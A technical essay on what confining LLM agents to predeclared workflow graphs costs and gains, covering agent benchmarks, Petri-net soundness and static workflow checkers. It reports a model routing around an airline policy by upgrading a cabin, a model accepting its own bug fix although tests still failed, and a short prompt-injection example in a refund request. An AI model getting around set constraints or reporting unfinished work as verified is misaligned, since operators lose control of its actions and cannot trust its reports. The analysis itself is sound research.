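# The capability cost of confining AI agents to predeclared workflows

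## What a predeclared workflow takes away from an agent

An AI agent is a program in which a large language model uses tools to work on a task, for example by searching a database, running code, sending a message or moving money. Developers can let the model choose each step as it goes, or they can write the steps beforehand as a graph and have ordinary software make the model follow them. A fixed graph makes the agent easier to predict and check, but it also rules out some actions, including useful ones. The capability cost of confinement is the amount of useful work lost as a result. This cost varies a great deal between tasks, and on some it is negative because the agent does better with the graph than without it.

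### The loop and the graph

Much of the vocabulary comes from Anthropic's 2024 essay *Building effective agents*. Anthropic calls a system a workflow if predefined code paths steer the model and its tools, and an agent if the model directs its own process and tool use.

A free agent is a model that runs in a loop and picks its own actions. At each step, the model reads the record of what has happened so far and chooses an action, and the surrounding software carries it out and adds the result to the record. The pattern goes back to *ReAct* (2022), which interleaved actions with written reasoning. The reasoning steps, or "thoughts", change nothing outside the model, so new information comes only from actions. Li, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Environment Engineering for Large Language Models*, write the agent's behaviour as a policy $\pi(a_t \mid h_t)$, the probability of each possible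 action $a_t$ given the history $h_t$ of everything the agent has observed and done. A surprising result becomes part of $h_t$ and shifts the probabilities for the next step. The agent can therefore change course without anyone having planned for the surprise, which *SemaClaw* (2026) describes as self-correction.

A workflow graph is a set of steps and permitted transitions between them, written before a run begins. *A Survey on Agent Workflow* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) represents it as a directed graph whose nodes are decision points and whose arrows show the order or the dependencies. If the agent cannot change the graph during the run, the graph is a predeclared workflow. Confining the agent to it means that the software refuses any action outside the graph. The model still receives observations, but it can respond only with what the current step and its outgoing arrows allow.

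### A refund that fits and a refund that does not

Refunds fall on both sides of Anthropic's distinction. The company lists refund requests among the customer queries that a workflow can route to a process of their own, and it also lists customer support, refunds included, as a natural job for open-ended agents. A simple refund workflow might look like this:

```
receive ─┬─ check parcel ───┬─ decide ─┬─ approve ── pay ─┬─ close
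         └─ check payment ──┘          └─ reject ─────────┘
```

Suppose a customer asks for a 40-euro refund on a kettle. The software opens a case and checks in parallel whether the parcel has reached the warehouse and whether the original payment went through. Both checks succeed. The model compares the customer's reason with the returns policy and approves the refund, the payment service sends 40 euros to the card, and the case closes. An agent free to choose its own steps would reach the same result with the same tools, so confinement takes away no capability here.

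Now suppose that the customer's bank has closed the card since the purchase. Both checks still succeed and the model still approves, but the payment service returns an error. A free agent could read the error, ask the customer for another account, pay into that one and finish. The confined agent may understand the problem equally well, and may even write out the right remedy during the "pay" step. But the only arrow out of "pay" leads to "close", and no step lets the agent ask the customer anything. It can only retry the payment, which will fail again, or stop. If the graph lets the case move on after any reply from the payment service, the agent will close the case without paying the customer. A graph can pass every mathematical test of its form (Petri net theory calls the relevant property soundness) and still lack a path for this customer.

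Free agents do find such paths in practice, including some that their designers would not welcome. In one scenario from τ²-bench, a benchmark of customer-service tasks, a traveller wants to change a basic economy booking. The airline's policy forbids that, and the benchmark expects a refusal. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 4.5*, the model instead upgraded the cabin, which the policy allowed, and then changed the flights, which the policy allowed for the new cabin. The benchmark scored this as a failure. Anthropic regarded the solution as legitimate but conceded that elsewhere a clever route around intended constraints could count as gaming the rules. An agent that finds another account for the kettle refund might also find one that company policy excludes, and a graph prevents both.

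### Who writes the graph, when it is fixed, and whether it binds

Giving an agent a workflow involves at least three choices, and a developer can make each one separately.

One difference among workflows is who writes them. A refunds department may write a single graph for all its cases, or a model may write one for a single task. In a single-shot plan, for example, the model writes a complete branching program before it has looked at anything. People and models can also share the work. In COVENANT, a system from Ant Group, people write instructions in everyday prose, and a compiler turns them into a graph, using a language model to interpret individual passages.

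In *From Static Templates to Dynamic Runtime Graphs*, Yue, Bhandari and colleagues (2026) distinguish structure that developers set before deployment, structure that the system generates just before a particular run, and structure that changes during the run. A predeclared workflow can have either of the first two kinds, and it can include branches. Yue and colleagues count a branch such as "if retrieval fails, retry once" as fixed structure, because its author wrote it in advance. The refund graph could have had a branch for closed cards if someone had thought of it.

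A graph can bind the model or merely inform it, and the two easily mix, as in the customer-service benchmark *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024). Its agents receive the company's policy as a text document. The tools enforce some of the rules, such as by returning an error if the agent enters a payment method that is not in the customer's profile. Other rules appear only in the policy text. For example, the policy sets out how many free bags each class of passenger gets, but the booking tool accepts whatever number of paid bags the agent enters.

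Advice of this kind is a weak constraint. *PolicyGuide* (2026) cites FlowBench, a 2024 benchmark on which even strong models had trouble following the workflows they were given. *COVENANT* (Wang, Zheng and Wei, 2026) tested the effect of enforcement by tightening control in stages, using one agent and one model on 85 cases. The agent solved 40.0% of the cases on its own and 42.4% when the software let the model choose only among actions whose preconditions held. The figure rose to 70.6% when a controller showed the model one step at a time and determined when to move on. Adding checks on the result of each step raised it to 74.1%. The individual increments are rough because the variants came from two versions of the software, but most of the gain came when the controller took over the path.

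Some methods constrain an agent more than a document in the prompt but less than a controller that dictates its path. In *AgentLTL*, Elkoussy and Perez (2026) blocked tool calls that broke a procedural rule and sent the model a warning, but let the call through if the model insisted. Compliance improved for five of seven models. A stricter variant ended the run after repeated violations of the same rule. It was the worst setting for four of the seven models, because an agent cannot recover from a mistake once its run is over. In *MENTOR*, Anand, Chatzi and colleagues (2026) similarly argue that a refusal alone gives the agent no clue how to make progress, so their system adds guidance on what to do next.

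A model confined to a workflow can still reason within each step. *LLM-as-Code* (Qi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) proposes agents in which an ordinary program does the looping and branching and calls the model only where a task needs judgement. Its example is a job that fetches eight web pages, summarises each and writes a report. A free agent may fetch one page twice and forget another, which a three-line loop prevents. Within each call the model reasons as it likes and may use any tool the step needs, but it cannot alter the program's path. (The design is not fully predeclared, since one call can trigger others and the graph grows during the run. A program can therefore enforce the path without all of it being fixed in advance.) How much freedom the model keeps depends on the size of the steps. "Compare the reason with the returns policy" leaves little, while "Resolve the complaint with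 any tool you need" lets the model act as a free agent within that step.

### Why people confine agents

The usual reason for confining an agent to a workflow is predictability. Anthropic recommends workflows for well-defined tasks because they behave consistently, and warns that autonomous agents' errors can compound. Qi and colleagues make the stronger claim that no improvement in models will remove the problem. A free agent samples each control decision from a probability distribution, so every decision has some chance of being wrong, and the risk of an error grows with each one. If each decision is right 99% of the time, all 50 decisions in a run will be right only about 61% of the time.

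That arithmetic assumes that every mistake is final, whereas a free agent sees the results of its actions and can often repair its mistakes. Qi and colleagues answer that the decision to repair is also sampled, so reflection lowers the error rate without providing a guarantee. This is true, but the value of a guarantee depends on the action. It matters more for a refund, which loses money if it runs twice, than for a web search, where a repeat wastes only a few seconds.

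Confinement also helps auditors. *SoK* (2026), a survey of reusable skills for agents, describes enforced workflows as less flexible but more reliable, with a clear audit trail. In the refund process, an auditor can trust that the payment check ran before any money was sent. Another common motive is to save computation, since free agents tend to use more, but confinement doesn't always reduce it. Wang and colleagues' controller raised the number of model calls per case from 8.9 to 11.3 and made each case take about two and a half times as long.

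The remaining motive is security. In a prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in material that the model will read. A refund request might contain a sentence telling the agent to refund every order the customer has placed. The refund graph has no step that does this, so the agent cannot comply. The sentence could still influence the choice between "approve" and "reject", which the graph leaves to the model. *SoK* adds that an attacker who can edit the workflow rules defeats the protection altogether.

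### Measuring the cost

The capability cost is a subtraction:

$$\text{capability cost} = \text{success rate of the free agent} - \text{success rate of the confined agent}$$

The result is meaningful only if both agents have the same model, tools, tasks, step limit and number of attempts. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* points out that evaluating "an agent" means evaluating the model and the software around it together. Qi and colleagues' comparison falls short of this standard. On three groups of computer-use tasks from the OSWorld benchmark, their program-controlled agent scored 86.8%, while the same model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, scored 72.1% without their program. But they took the lower figure from a public leaderboard, where the limit was 100 steps, while their agent had 15. The smaller limit makes their agent's score more striking, but the comparison is still not fair, because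 they list steps and not model calls, and the two setups may have differed in much besides whether a program or the model controlled the path. Yue and colleagues ask researchers to report tokens, model and tool calls, running time, retries and fallbacks because a workflow can look better merely by using more computation.

The number of attempts needs the same care. Pass@1 is the share of tasks that an agent solves at the first try, and pass@k the share it solves in at least one of k tries. Yao and colleagues estimate pass@k by running each task n times, counting the successes c, and averaging over tasks:

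$$\text{pass@}k = \mathbb{E}_{\text{task}}\left[1 - \binom{n-c}{k} \Big/ \binom{n}{k}\right]$$

The fraction is the chance that k runs picked at random from the n all fail. A stricter measure, pass^k, is the chance that all k tries succeed. At a success rate of 75% per try, pass@3 is about 98% and pass^3 is about 42%.

The choice of k can greatly change the measured capability cost. Suppose a free agent finds the remedy in the closed card case one time in four. With one try each, it leads the confined agent by 25 percentage points. With ten tries, its pass@10 is about 94%, while the confined agent remains at zero because its graph contains no path to the remedy. For refunds, the larger figure would be misleading, because a company cannot pay a customer ten times and keep the best result. Pass@k suits work such as coding, where a test can identify the good attempt and the failed ones do no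 harm.

The measured loss from confinement also depends on how success is defined. τ-bench compares the database at the end of a conversation with the correct final state, and checks that the agent gave the customer the required information. Yao and colleagues acknowledge that an agent can pass this test after breaking the policy, for example by issuing a return without the customer's explicit confirmation. When following the procedure is part of the job, this grading overrates the unconfined agent and overstates how much capability confinement takes away.

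The capability cost can be negative because a graph removes bad options along with good ones. A free agent can skip a required check, take the wrong branch or declare the job finished too early, and a controller can prevent much of that. In their main experiment, Wang and colleagues ran 120 cases with five kinds of agent software and five models, for a total of 3,000 pairs of free and controlled runs. The free agents solved 43.2% and the controlled agents 73.1%, a capability cost of minus 29.9 points. In 1,081 pairs only the controlled agent succeeded, and in 184 only the free agent did, so the controller lost about one in seven of the free agents' successes. The controlled runs also used more computation, and on most cases they had help from benchmark-specific rules that tidied up the model's tool calls, so the graph was not the only difference between the two sides.

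Airline service was the only group of tasks where confinement lowered performance, by 4 points. Five tasks accounted for most of the lost runs. In one of them, the customer wanted to cancel every reservation of a certain kind, and the agents did worse under the controller in 24 of the 25 combinations of software and model. The workflow did not explicitly provide for repeating a cancellation, and the confined agent often cancelled one reservation and stopped.

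## What a soundness check proves and which faults it misses

In the closed-card case, the confined agent failed because nobody had drawn the path it needed. A graph can also fail because its author drew a path wrongly, so that cases stop halfway or go through the same step twice. Such mistakes raise the capability cost without making the agent more predictable. They are also the easiest to remove, because software can find them before the first case arrives, without running the model and without any information about refunds. The standard test checks for a property called soundness, which comes from the theory of Petri nets, a notation for processes that goes back to Carl Adam Petri's work in the 1960s.

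### Places, transitions and tokens

A Petri net has two kinds of node. Places stand for conditions, such as "parcel checked", and transitions stand for steps, such as "pay". Arrows run only from places to transitions or from transitions to places. Places can hold tokens, and the distribution of tokens over the places is the net's marking, or state.

Tokens move when a transition fires. Under the rule that van der Aalst sets out in *The Application of Petri Nets to Workflow Management*, a transition can fire if each of its input places holds at least one token. Firing removes one token from every input place and adds one to every output place. If ${}^\bullet t$ is the set of input places of a transition $t$, and $t^\bullet$ the set of its output places, then firing $t$ changes the number of tokens in each place $p$ from $M(p)$ to

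$$M'(p) = M(p) - [p \in {}^\bullet t] + [p \in t^\bullet],$$

where a square bracket counts as 1 if the statement inside it is true and as 0 otherwise.

The refund graph becomes a Petri net with eight transitions and nine places:

| Step | Takes a token from | Puts a token in |
|---|---|---|
| receive | start | parcel due, payment due |
| check parcel | parcel due | parcel checked |
| check payment | payment due | payment checked |
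| decide | parcel checked, payment checked | decided |
| approve | decided | approved |
| reject | decided | settled |
| pay | approved | settled |
| close | settled | end |

"Receive" produces two tokens, so the two checks can run in either order or at the same time. "Decide" needs both results, so it waits for the slower check. It then puts one token in "decided", which either "approve" or "reject" can take, but not both.

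Van der Aalst calls a Petri net a workflow net if it has one start place with no incoming arrows, one end place with no outgoing arrows, and nothing that lies off the paths between them. These requirements concern only the shape of the drawing, and a net can meet them and still jam. He therefore adds a condition on its behaviour. Write $i$ for the marking with one token in the start place and nothing elsewhere, $o$ for the marking with one token in the end place and nothing elsewhere, and $M \to^* M'$ if some sequence of firings (possibly empty) leads from $M$ to $M'$. The net is sound if three things hold:

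1. A case can always still finish: $\forall M\; (i \to^* M) \Rightarrow (M \to^* o)$.
2. It finishes cleanly. Once a token arrives in the end place, no other token remains anywhere: $\forall M\; (i \to^* M \wedge M \geq o) \Rightarrow (M = o)$.
3. No step is dead, meaning that for every transition $t$ there is a reachable marking in which $t$ can fire: $\forall t\; \exists M, M'\; (i \to^* M \xrightarrow{t} M')$.

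### Three versions of the refund net

One can test a net this small for soundness by moving the tokens by hand, which people who work with Petri nets call the token game. After "receive", "parcel due" and "payment due" each hold a token. The two checks move these tokens on, in either order. "Decide" merges them into one, which travels through "approve" and "pay", or through "reject", to "settled" and then to the end. The net can reach nine markings. It is sound because the end is reachable from all nine, the end token is always alone when it arrives, and every step fires in at least one run.

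Now suppose the developer gets the join before "decide" wrong. Both checks put their token into one shared place, "checked", and "decide" takes a single token from it. This join is meant for alternative branches, but the two checks run in parallel. The parcel check finishes first and puts a token in "checked". "Decide" can then fire, the model approves, the payment service sends 40 euros, and the case closes before anyone has looked at the original payment. A token is still waiting in "payment due". When the payment check runs, it puts a second token in "checked", and "decide" fires again. If the model approves again, the customer receives a total of 80 euros for a 40-euro kettle. This double-payment net breaks the first two conditions of soundness, since the end place receives a token while another is still elsewhere in the net, and the net can then never finish with just one token in the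 end place. It satisfies the third condition because every step can fire.

The opposite mistake is to join two alternative branches as if they were parallel. Suppose "pay" puts a token in the place "paid", "reject" puts one in "rejected", and "close" waits for both. If the model approves a request, the customer receives 40 euros and a token arrives in "paid", but none ever arrives in "rejected", so the case stays open forever. A rejected case also stays open, because no token arrives in "paid". The net breaks the first and third conditions, since "close" can never fire. It meets the second only because no token ever reaches the end.

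Van der Aalst illustrates soundness with a faulty Petri net for handling customer complaints. Some sequences of time-outs and replies leave a token behind in an intermediate place, and another sequence runs the final processing step twice.

All three versions of the refund net have the same steps and the same arrows between them. An ordinary flowchart would show two arrows entering "decide" and two entering "close", but not whether each step waits for one of them or for both. The places in a Petri net make that explicit.

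### How hard it is to check

A theorem replaces the three conditions for soundness with two properties that Petri net researchers had already studied for decades. It extends the net with one transition, "reopen", which takes a token from the end place and puts one in the start place. The original net is sound exactly when the extended net is live and bounded. A net is live if, whatever has happened so far, every transition can still fire at some later point. It is bounded if some fixed number limits the tokens that any place can ever hold. This theorem is why standard Petri net techniques are enough to verify a workflow, as Van der Aalst had argued in *Verification of Workflow Nets*.

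Suppose the net is sound. "Reopen" can fire only when the end place holds a token, and at that point all other places are empty, so firing it restores the starting marking. From any marking, the case can therefore finish, reopen and proceed to any step, which makes the joined net live. If the joined net were unbounded, it could go from some marking $M$ to a larger one, $M + X$. The firings that take $M$ to the end would also work from $M + X$, and would leave the surplus $X$ in the net along with the end token. This would violate the second condition, so the joined net is bounded.

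Conversely, suppose that the joined net is live and bounded. If a case could finish with leftover tokens $X$, reopening it would start a new run with $X$ still in the net. That run could leave $2X$, and the tokens would pile up without limit, contradicting boundedness. So every case finishes cleanly. Because the net is live, "reopen" can always fire again eventually, so the end is always reachable, and there are no dead steps.

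Each faulty refund net fails one property. In the double-payment net, each reopened case can leave another token in "payment due", so the joined net is unbounded. In the stuck net, no transition can fire once the token reaches "paid" or "rejected", so the joined net is not live.

For nets in general, deciding soundness is EXPSPACE-complete, as Blondin, Mazowiecki and Offtermatt (2022) proved in *The complexity of soundness in workflow nets*. An algorithm may need memory that grows exponentially with the size of the net, and the problem is as hard as any problem solvable within that much memory. This result still improved on the theorem alone, which required testing liveness. That test is at least as hard as the general reachability problem for Petri nets, which can take time and memory that grow faster than any tower of exponentials of fixed height. Blondin and colleagues avoided it by testing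 whether the joined net can always return to its starting marking.

They also settled the complexity of checking generalised soundness, which requires a net to work for any number of tokens in the start place, whereas van der Aalst's classical version considers only one. One of their small examples is sound with one token but can deadlock when it starts with two. Generalised soundness matters when building large workflows out of small ones because, unlike classical soundness, it still holds when sound nets are combined. Checking it is PSPACE-complete and so needs only polynomial memory, even though the property covers infinitely many starting markings. This is possible because a net that fails for some number of tokens also fails for a fairly small number, and the algorithm can avoid the computationally demanding test for boundedness.

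Most workflows that people write are much easier than these worst cases. In a free-choice net, transitions that share one input place share all of them, so the choice between them never depends on what is happening elsewhere in the net. The refund net has this form. Van der Aalst's correct version of the complaints net does not, since "process complaint" and "archive" both depend on the place that marks the end of the questionnaire stage but otherwise wait for different things. For free-choice nets, an algorithm can test liveness and boundedness together in polynomial time, even though testing either property alone is hard. In a companion paper, *Verifying generalised and structural soundness of workflow nets via relaxations*, the same three researchers note that many real workflow nets are free-choice and that classical and generalised soundness coincide for them. (The good news has limits.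 If a workflow can cancel work in progress by emptying places, soundness is undecidable in general, as van der Aalst, van Hee and colleagues showed in *Soundness of Workflow Nets with Reset Arcs*.)

*Analysis on Demand* (Fahland, Favre and colleagues, 2011) checked 735 industrial process models from financial services, telecommunications and other fields for deadlocks and missing synchronisation, the faults in the stuck net and the double-payment net respectively. With three different tools and techniques, a check took a few milliseconds, which is fast enough to run while someone is still drawing the model.

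### Errors in published process models

Companies rarely publish their process models, so error rates are hard to find. The software company SAP is an exception. Its reference model is a public collection of more than 600 non-trivial business processes. In *Faulty EPCs in the SAP Reference Model*, Mendling, Moser and colleagues automatically translated these processes into a workflow language and checked them with a verifier based on Petri nets. At least 34 of the processes, about 5.6%, contained errors. A related study, *A quantitative analysis of faulty EPCs in the SAP reference model*, then used logistic regression on 15 characteristics of the models, such as size, to look for predictors of error.

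The 5.6% figure is a lower bound, partly because the verifier tested relaxed soundness, a property weaker than classical soundness. It requires only that every step lies on at least one run that finishes properly. For example, a refund net might have two checks that can each succeed or fail, with "approve" waiting for two successes and "reject" waiting for two failures. Every step lies on a run that finishes properly, so the net passes. But if the parcel has arrived and the payment is missing, the case waits forever. A test for classical soundness would catch this mistake, which is easy to make because people tend to think of the cases where both checks succeed or both fail.

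These were reference models, which a large software company published for others to build on, so one would expect them to be cleaner than a department's private drafts. *Instantaneous, Comprehensible, and Fixable Soundness Checking of Realistic BPMN Models* (Kräuter, Stünkel and colleagues, 2024) still describes control-flow errors such as deadlocks as common in business process models, for which BPMN is a widely used graphical notation. The paper's tool finds such errors instantly and proposes repairs. The mathematics was available by the late 1990s and the checks run in milliseconds, so errors probably remain because people seldom run the checks.

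The capability cost that comes from an unsound graph is avoidable. A deadlock in the graph would make even a perfect model fail. An experiment that compares a free agent with one confined to an unsound graph therefore measures the graph's mistakes along with the effect of confinement.

### Static checks for agent graphs

Agent developers mostly build their graphs in code, with frameworks such as LangGraph and AutoGen, and do not draw Petri nets. Xavier, Jolly and colleagues (2026), in *Agentproof*, wrote a tool that extracts the graph from four such frameworks and applies six checks:

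- The entry leads to every exit.
- Every step that the entry leads to can itself reach an exit.
- Every step except an exit has an outgoing arrow.
- Every arrow out of a routing step is conditional.
- The graph contains a step for human approval, if the operator requires one.
- Every tool step declares which tools it uses.

The checks are useful and fast. In one of the test workflows, an agent sorts incoming email, but the step that drafts replies to normal-priority messages has no arrow to the step that sends them. Agentproof reports the dead end and the path to it. In another workflow, several agents take turns brainstorming and have no way to stop. Checking a graph of 5,000 nodes takes about a tenth of a second, and the workflows in the collection had between 5 and 12 nodes.

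The tool found structural defects in 5 of 18 workflows and a missing human-approval step in 10, which the paper's abstract reports as 27% and 55%. Xavier and colleagues wrote the workflows themselves and deliberately included typical mistakes, so, as they state, the figures are not base rates for real agent systems. A missing approval step is also not always a defect, since some low-risk tasks need no human. The approval check is weak for LangGraph workflows, because the tool identifies a human step by looking for the word "human" in its name.

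The first three checks resemble soundness, but they follow one path at a time through an ordinary directed graph. Agentproof's model records whether the arrows leaving a step are parallel or conditional, but not whether a step with several incoming arrows waits for all of them. The checks would therefore give the three refund nets identical results and miss both the double payment and the deadlock. To rule out those faults, a developer needs a check that accounts for how the framework handles joins.

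*Automated Safety Analysis for Agentic Workflows* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) presents such a checker, called APSIS. Before building it, the team collected 861 issue reports from 13 open-source agent frameworks and classed 783 of them as workflow bugs. Only about a quarter of these bugs were visible in the topology, for example as a route to a step that does not exist. The rest depended on how a step or a piece of shared data behaves when the workflow runs. If both refund checks write their result to the same field, and the framework keeps only the latest value, the check that finishes second erases the other's result, even though the graph is well formed. Chen and colleagues found this kind of bug in an example workflow that NVIDIA distributes with its agent toolkit.

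The survey counted a defect as a workflow bug only if the workflow's static description differed between the faulty and repaired versions, and it excluded problems with configuration or model quality. Its proportions therefore do not show that a quarter of agent failures are structural, or how often a sound graph produces a bad result because the model chose badly.

On 135 faulty workflows and their repaired versions, APSIS flagged 84% of the faulty ones, and 91% of its warnings were correct. With its structural rules alone, it flagged only half of the faulty ones. The frameworks' own validators accepted all 135. Language models asked to judge the workflows (GPT-5.5, Opus 4.8 and DeepSeek-V4) caught 77% to 88% of the faults, about as many as APSIS. But they also flagged 49% to 67% of the repaired versions, compared with 8% for APSIS.

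The 91% of warnings that were correct depends on half the workflows in the test being faulty. If only one in ten were faulty, about 54% of warnings would be correct at the same detection and false-alarm rates. That is still tolerable for a check that takes less than a second. The results from outside the test set are more persuasive. Chen and colleagues ran APSIS on workflows from more than 40 active open-source projects and found 36 previously unreported bugs, of which the maintainers have fixed 33 and confirmed the other three.

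One of the 36 is the double-payment fault. In a project called SurfSense, a developer had joined two parallel branches with two separate arrows, without the explicit instruction LangGraph needs to wait for both, and the step after the join ran twice. The fault is easy to miss in testing because LangGraph runs steps in rounds, and if both branches finish in the same round, the next step runs only once. The refund workflow would behave correctly with two one-step checks. If a developer later added a step to the payment branch, the branches would finish in different rounds and "decide" would run twice.

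The first soundness condition guarantees only that a case can always finish. To conclude that it will finish, van der Aalst assumed fairness, meaning roughly that whoever makes the choices will not repeat a loop forever. He considered this reasonable for office work, where people and ordinary software make the choices. The assumption is harder to justify in an agent workflow, where the exit from a loop may depend on a value that the model produces. The refund graph would still be sound if it allowed unlimited requests for another photograph of the damaged kettle, but a case would never finish if the model judged every photograph inadequate. Chen and colleagues therefore hold that the developer has to add an explicit limit to such loops.

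The same paper describes a simpler runaway, in which a workflow ran up a $47,000 bill. Its "verify" step always led back to "analyze", and no arrow led out of the cycle. That graph was unsound, and either Agentproof's second check or a soundness test would have caught it.

### What Lean4Agent proves about the steps

A soundness proof treats "decide" as a box that takes in tokens and outputs one. In *Lean4Agent*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2026) also try to prove something about the contents of the boxes. They use Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check proofs. Their system has three layers. The first tests the structure of the workflow, including whether any step reads a variable that no earlier step has written. The second attaches preconditions and postconditions to each step. For "pay", a precondition might be that the case contains an approved amount, and a postcondition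 that it contains a receipt. Lean then checks that every step's preconditions follow from what earlier steps have established. The third examines the record of an actual run to see whether the steps did what they should have.

The second layer needs an assumption about the model, which the paper calls LLMExec. In symbols, for every step $s_i$ with underlying workflow node $v_i$, and every state $\Pi$ of the variables,

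$$\Pi \models \rho_i^{(pre)} \;\Rightarrow\; \exists\, \Pi' = LLM(v_i, \Pi) \;\wedge\; \Pi' \models \rho_i^{(post)}.$$

The proof assumes that if the preconditions $\rho_i^{(pre)}$ hold before step $i$, the model can produce a state $\Pi'$ in which the postconditions $\rho_i^{(post)}$ hold. It shows that the steps fit together if each one establishes its postconditions. But it assumes only that a good result is possible at each step, so a workflow that passes the check can still fail on any given run. A workflow that does not pass may still produce correct answers. Failing the check means that some step relies on something the specification does not provide.

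Workflows that passed the check tended to get better results. Wang, Huang and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.6 write 40 workflows, picked three that passed and three that failed for each of two benchmarks, and ran them with five models. On 50 hard programming tasks from SWE-bench Verified, the workflows that passed solved 58.27% on average and those that failed solved 43.47%. On 100 questions about AI papers, the figures were 36.60% and 27.53%. These differences are large enough that, when confined agents are compared with free ones, a poorly specified workflow could account for much of the measured loss of capability. With only six workflows per benchmark, though, it is hard to tell what caused the differences. The researchers observe that the passing workflows for programming also tended to have better retry loops and more sensible handling of context, which could have helped with or without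 a proof.

Simpler checks would miss most of the defects that the second layer found. In one programming workflow, each step ran without access to the earlier conversation, yet the instructions for "verify fix" referred to evidence from a previous step. Every arrow in the graph was in place, but the evidence never reached the step that needed it. On the paper-reading benchmark, 21 of the 40 workflows failed the full check, and only 8 still failed when the team removed the conditions that concern the graph as a whole. The team remarks that current models seldom make structural mistakes when they write workflows. If so, purely structural checks will matter less as models take over the writing, and checks on the flow of information will matter more.

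In one of the programming cases, the assumption failed even though the workflow had passed verification. During the run, the model fixed only a symptom of a bug in the Django web framework, and at "verify fix" it accepted the repair although tests were still failing. That step's postcondition was false, and every later step relied on it. The third layer later located the faulty step, and a run with revised instructions succeeded.

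### A sound graph and the wrong customer

Suppose Ana asks for a refund on her kettle and mentions that her neighbour Ben, who bought the same one, already got a refund. She gives both order numbers. The parcel has arrived, the payment went through, and the model approves the request. But it copies Ben's order number into the payment form, and the payment service sends 40 euros to Ben's card. The token moves from "approved" to "settled", and the case closes.

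This run has exactly the same markings as one that pays Ana. Soundness is a property of the markings that a net can reach, so no soundness check can distinguish the two runs. Van der Aalst deliberately modelled the state of a case, which the tokens represent, and left out its application data, such as the address of the person complaining. He also treated every choice as free, because nobody can fully model the people and programs that make the choices, and a proof that relied on a wrong model of them would be worthless. The 2011 survey *Soundness of workflow nets* (Verbeek, van der Aalst and colleagues) describes the anomalies that soundness excludes as those one can detect without domain knowledge. It takes domain knowledge to know that Ana's refund should go to Ana. For the same reason, a workflow that rejects every refund request and then closes the case is sound.

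Money can also go to the wrong person even when the model makes no mistake. If Ana's and Ben's cases run through one copy of the net, their tokens are indistinguishable, and "decide" may combine Ana's parcel check with Ben's payment check. A check for generalised soundness misses this fault because it covers only the number of tokens, not which case each belongs to. Van der Aalst suggests either running a separate copy of the net for each case or attaching a case number to every token and letting a transition fire only if the numbers match.

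Tokens that carry data could prevent the first error too. The token might hold the customer's identity, and "pay" might fire only if the card belongs to that customer. But someone has to think of this rule and write it down correctly, which is often the harder part. Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Safe LLM Agents*, reviewed 38 studies and concluded that specification is the bottleneck in verifying agents. On one benchmark, only 24.8% to 34.2% of language models' translations from ordinary language into a formal planning language had the right meaning. Smaller pieces of a specification seem easier to get right. Wang, Huang and colleagues checked 1,460 conditions that a model had written for individual workflow steps and judged 36 to be wrong. Correcting them changed none of the verdicts.

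Even with a correct rule, a workflow can pass the proof and still fail when it runs. In Lean4Agent, a developer could give "pay" the postcondition that the money has gone to the customer who opened the case. The second layer would assume that the model can meet this condition, and the workflow would pass. If the money went to Ben instead, only a check during or after the run would reveal the error.

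Putting the rule into the payment tool is simpler, as τ-bench does when its tools reject a payment method that is not in the customer's profile. Ben would then receive nothing. But the tool would return an error to the agent during "pay", and the refund graph, though sound, has no step for correcting the order number.

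## How unforeseen cases turn into lost capability

Ana would not get her refund because no arrow leads from the payment error to a step where the agent could correct the order number. Cases like hers add to the capability cost, which falls with each mistake the graph prevents. A short calculation shows how many unforeseen cases it would take for a free agent to do better than the workflow.

### The break-even point

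Let $c$ be the workflow's coverage, meaning the share of real cases for which the graph contains a path to a correct result. Let $s$ be the confined agent's success rate on those cases, and $e$ its success rate on the rest, counting any that it escalates to a person or a less confined agent. If $a$ is the free agent's success rate on all cases, then

$$\text{capability cost} = a - \left[cs + (1-c)e\right].$$

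As long as $s$ is larger than $e$, the cost is zero at a coverage of

$$c^* = \frac{a-e}{s-e}.$$

Suppose, for illustration, that the free agent solves 80% of all cases, and the confined agent solves 95% of the cases its workflow graph covers and none of the others. The two agents break even when the graph covers 0.80/0.95, or about 84%, of cases, so the graph can miss about one case in six before the confined agent does worse. If the confined agent solved only 78% of the covered cases, it would do worse than the free agent even if the graph covered every case.

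Escalation lowers the break-even coverage to 57% if it resolves 60% of the uncovered cases. But the software first has to detect that a case does not fit. If a person can solve 90% of the cases they receive, but the workflow detects only half of the misfits, $e$ is 45% and the break-even coverage is 70%. A payment error is easy to detect, but a refund sent to Ben's card looks like any other completed case.

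The free agent's average also conceals a difference between the two kinds of case. If it solves a share $a_1$ of the covered cases and $a_0$ of the uncovered ones, the capability cost becomes

$$c(a_1 - s) + (1-c)(a_0 - e).$$

The first term is negative when the graph helps with familiar cases, and the second is usually positive. A good overall score can hide a substantial second term. For example, the COVENANT controller did far better overall than the free agent but still failed in some runs where the free agent succeeded, although some of those may have been chance failures on covered cases.

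### Why length matters

If each step independently has a 2% chance of meeting an event that the graph does not provide for, coverage over $n$ steps is $0.98^n$, which is about 82% for ten steps and 36% for fifty. With the same 95% success on covered cases and no escalation, the confined agent solves 78% of the ten-step cases and 35% of the fifty-step cases. It outperforms a free agent that solves 80% only when cases have eight steps or fewer.

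A free agent would probably not keep its 80% over fifty steps, though, so it is fairer to compare the two agents step by step. Let $u$ be the chance of an unforeseen event and $r$ the free agent's chance of recovering from one. Let $\varepsilon_f$ and $\varepsilon_c$ be the chances that the free and the confined agent make a fatal mistake for any other reason. If these chances are small, the free agent loses a share of about $\varepsilon_f + u(1-r)$ of its runs at each step, and the confined agent loses about $\varepsilon_c + u$. Confinement is therefore better when

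$$\varepsilon_f - \varepsilon_c > ur.$$

If $u$ is 2% and the free agent recovers three times in four, the graph has to prevent a fatal mistake in more than 1.5% of steps. This threshold doesn't depend on the number of steps, so a longer task widens the gap between the agents without changing which one is ahead.

Much depends on $r$. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of agents for long tasks, concludes that noticing and recovering from failures matters more than the quality of each step. In *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026) had a language model annotate 95 failed runs of multi-agent systems. In 72% of them, evidence against the error had appeared before the run failed, and in 88% of those no agent acted on it. The sample excludes runs that an agent rescued, so it cannot be used to estimate $r$, but it does show that an agent may have the information it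 needs to recover and still not use it.

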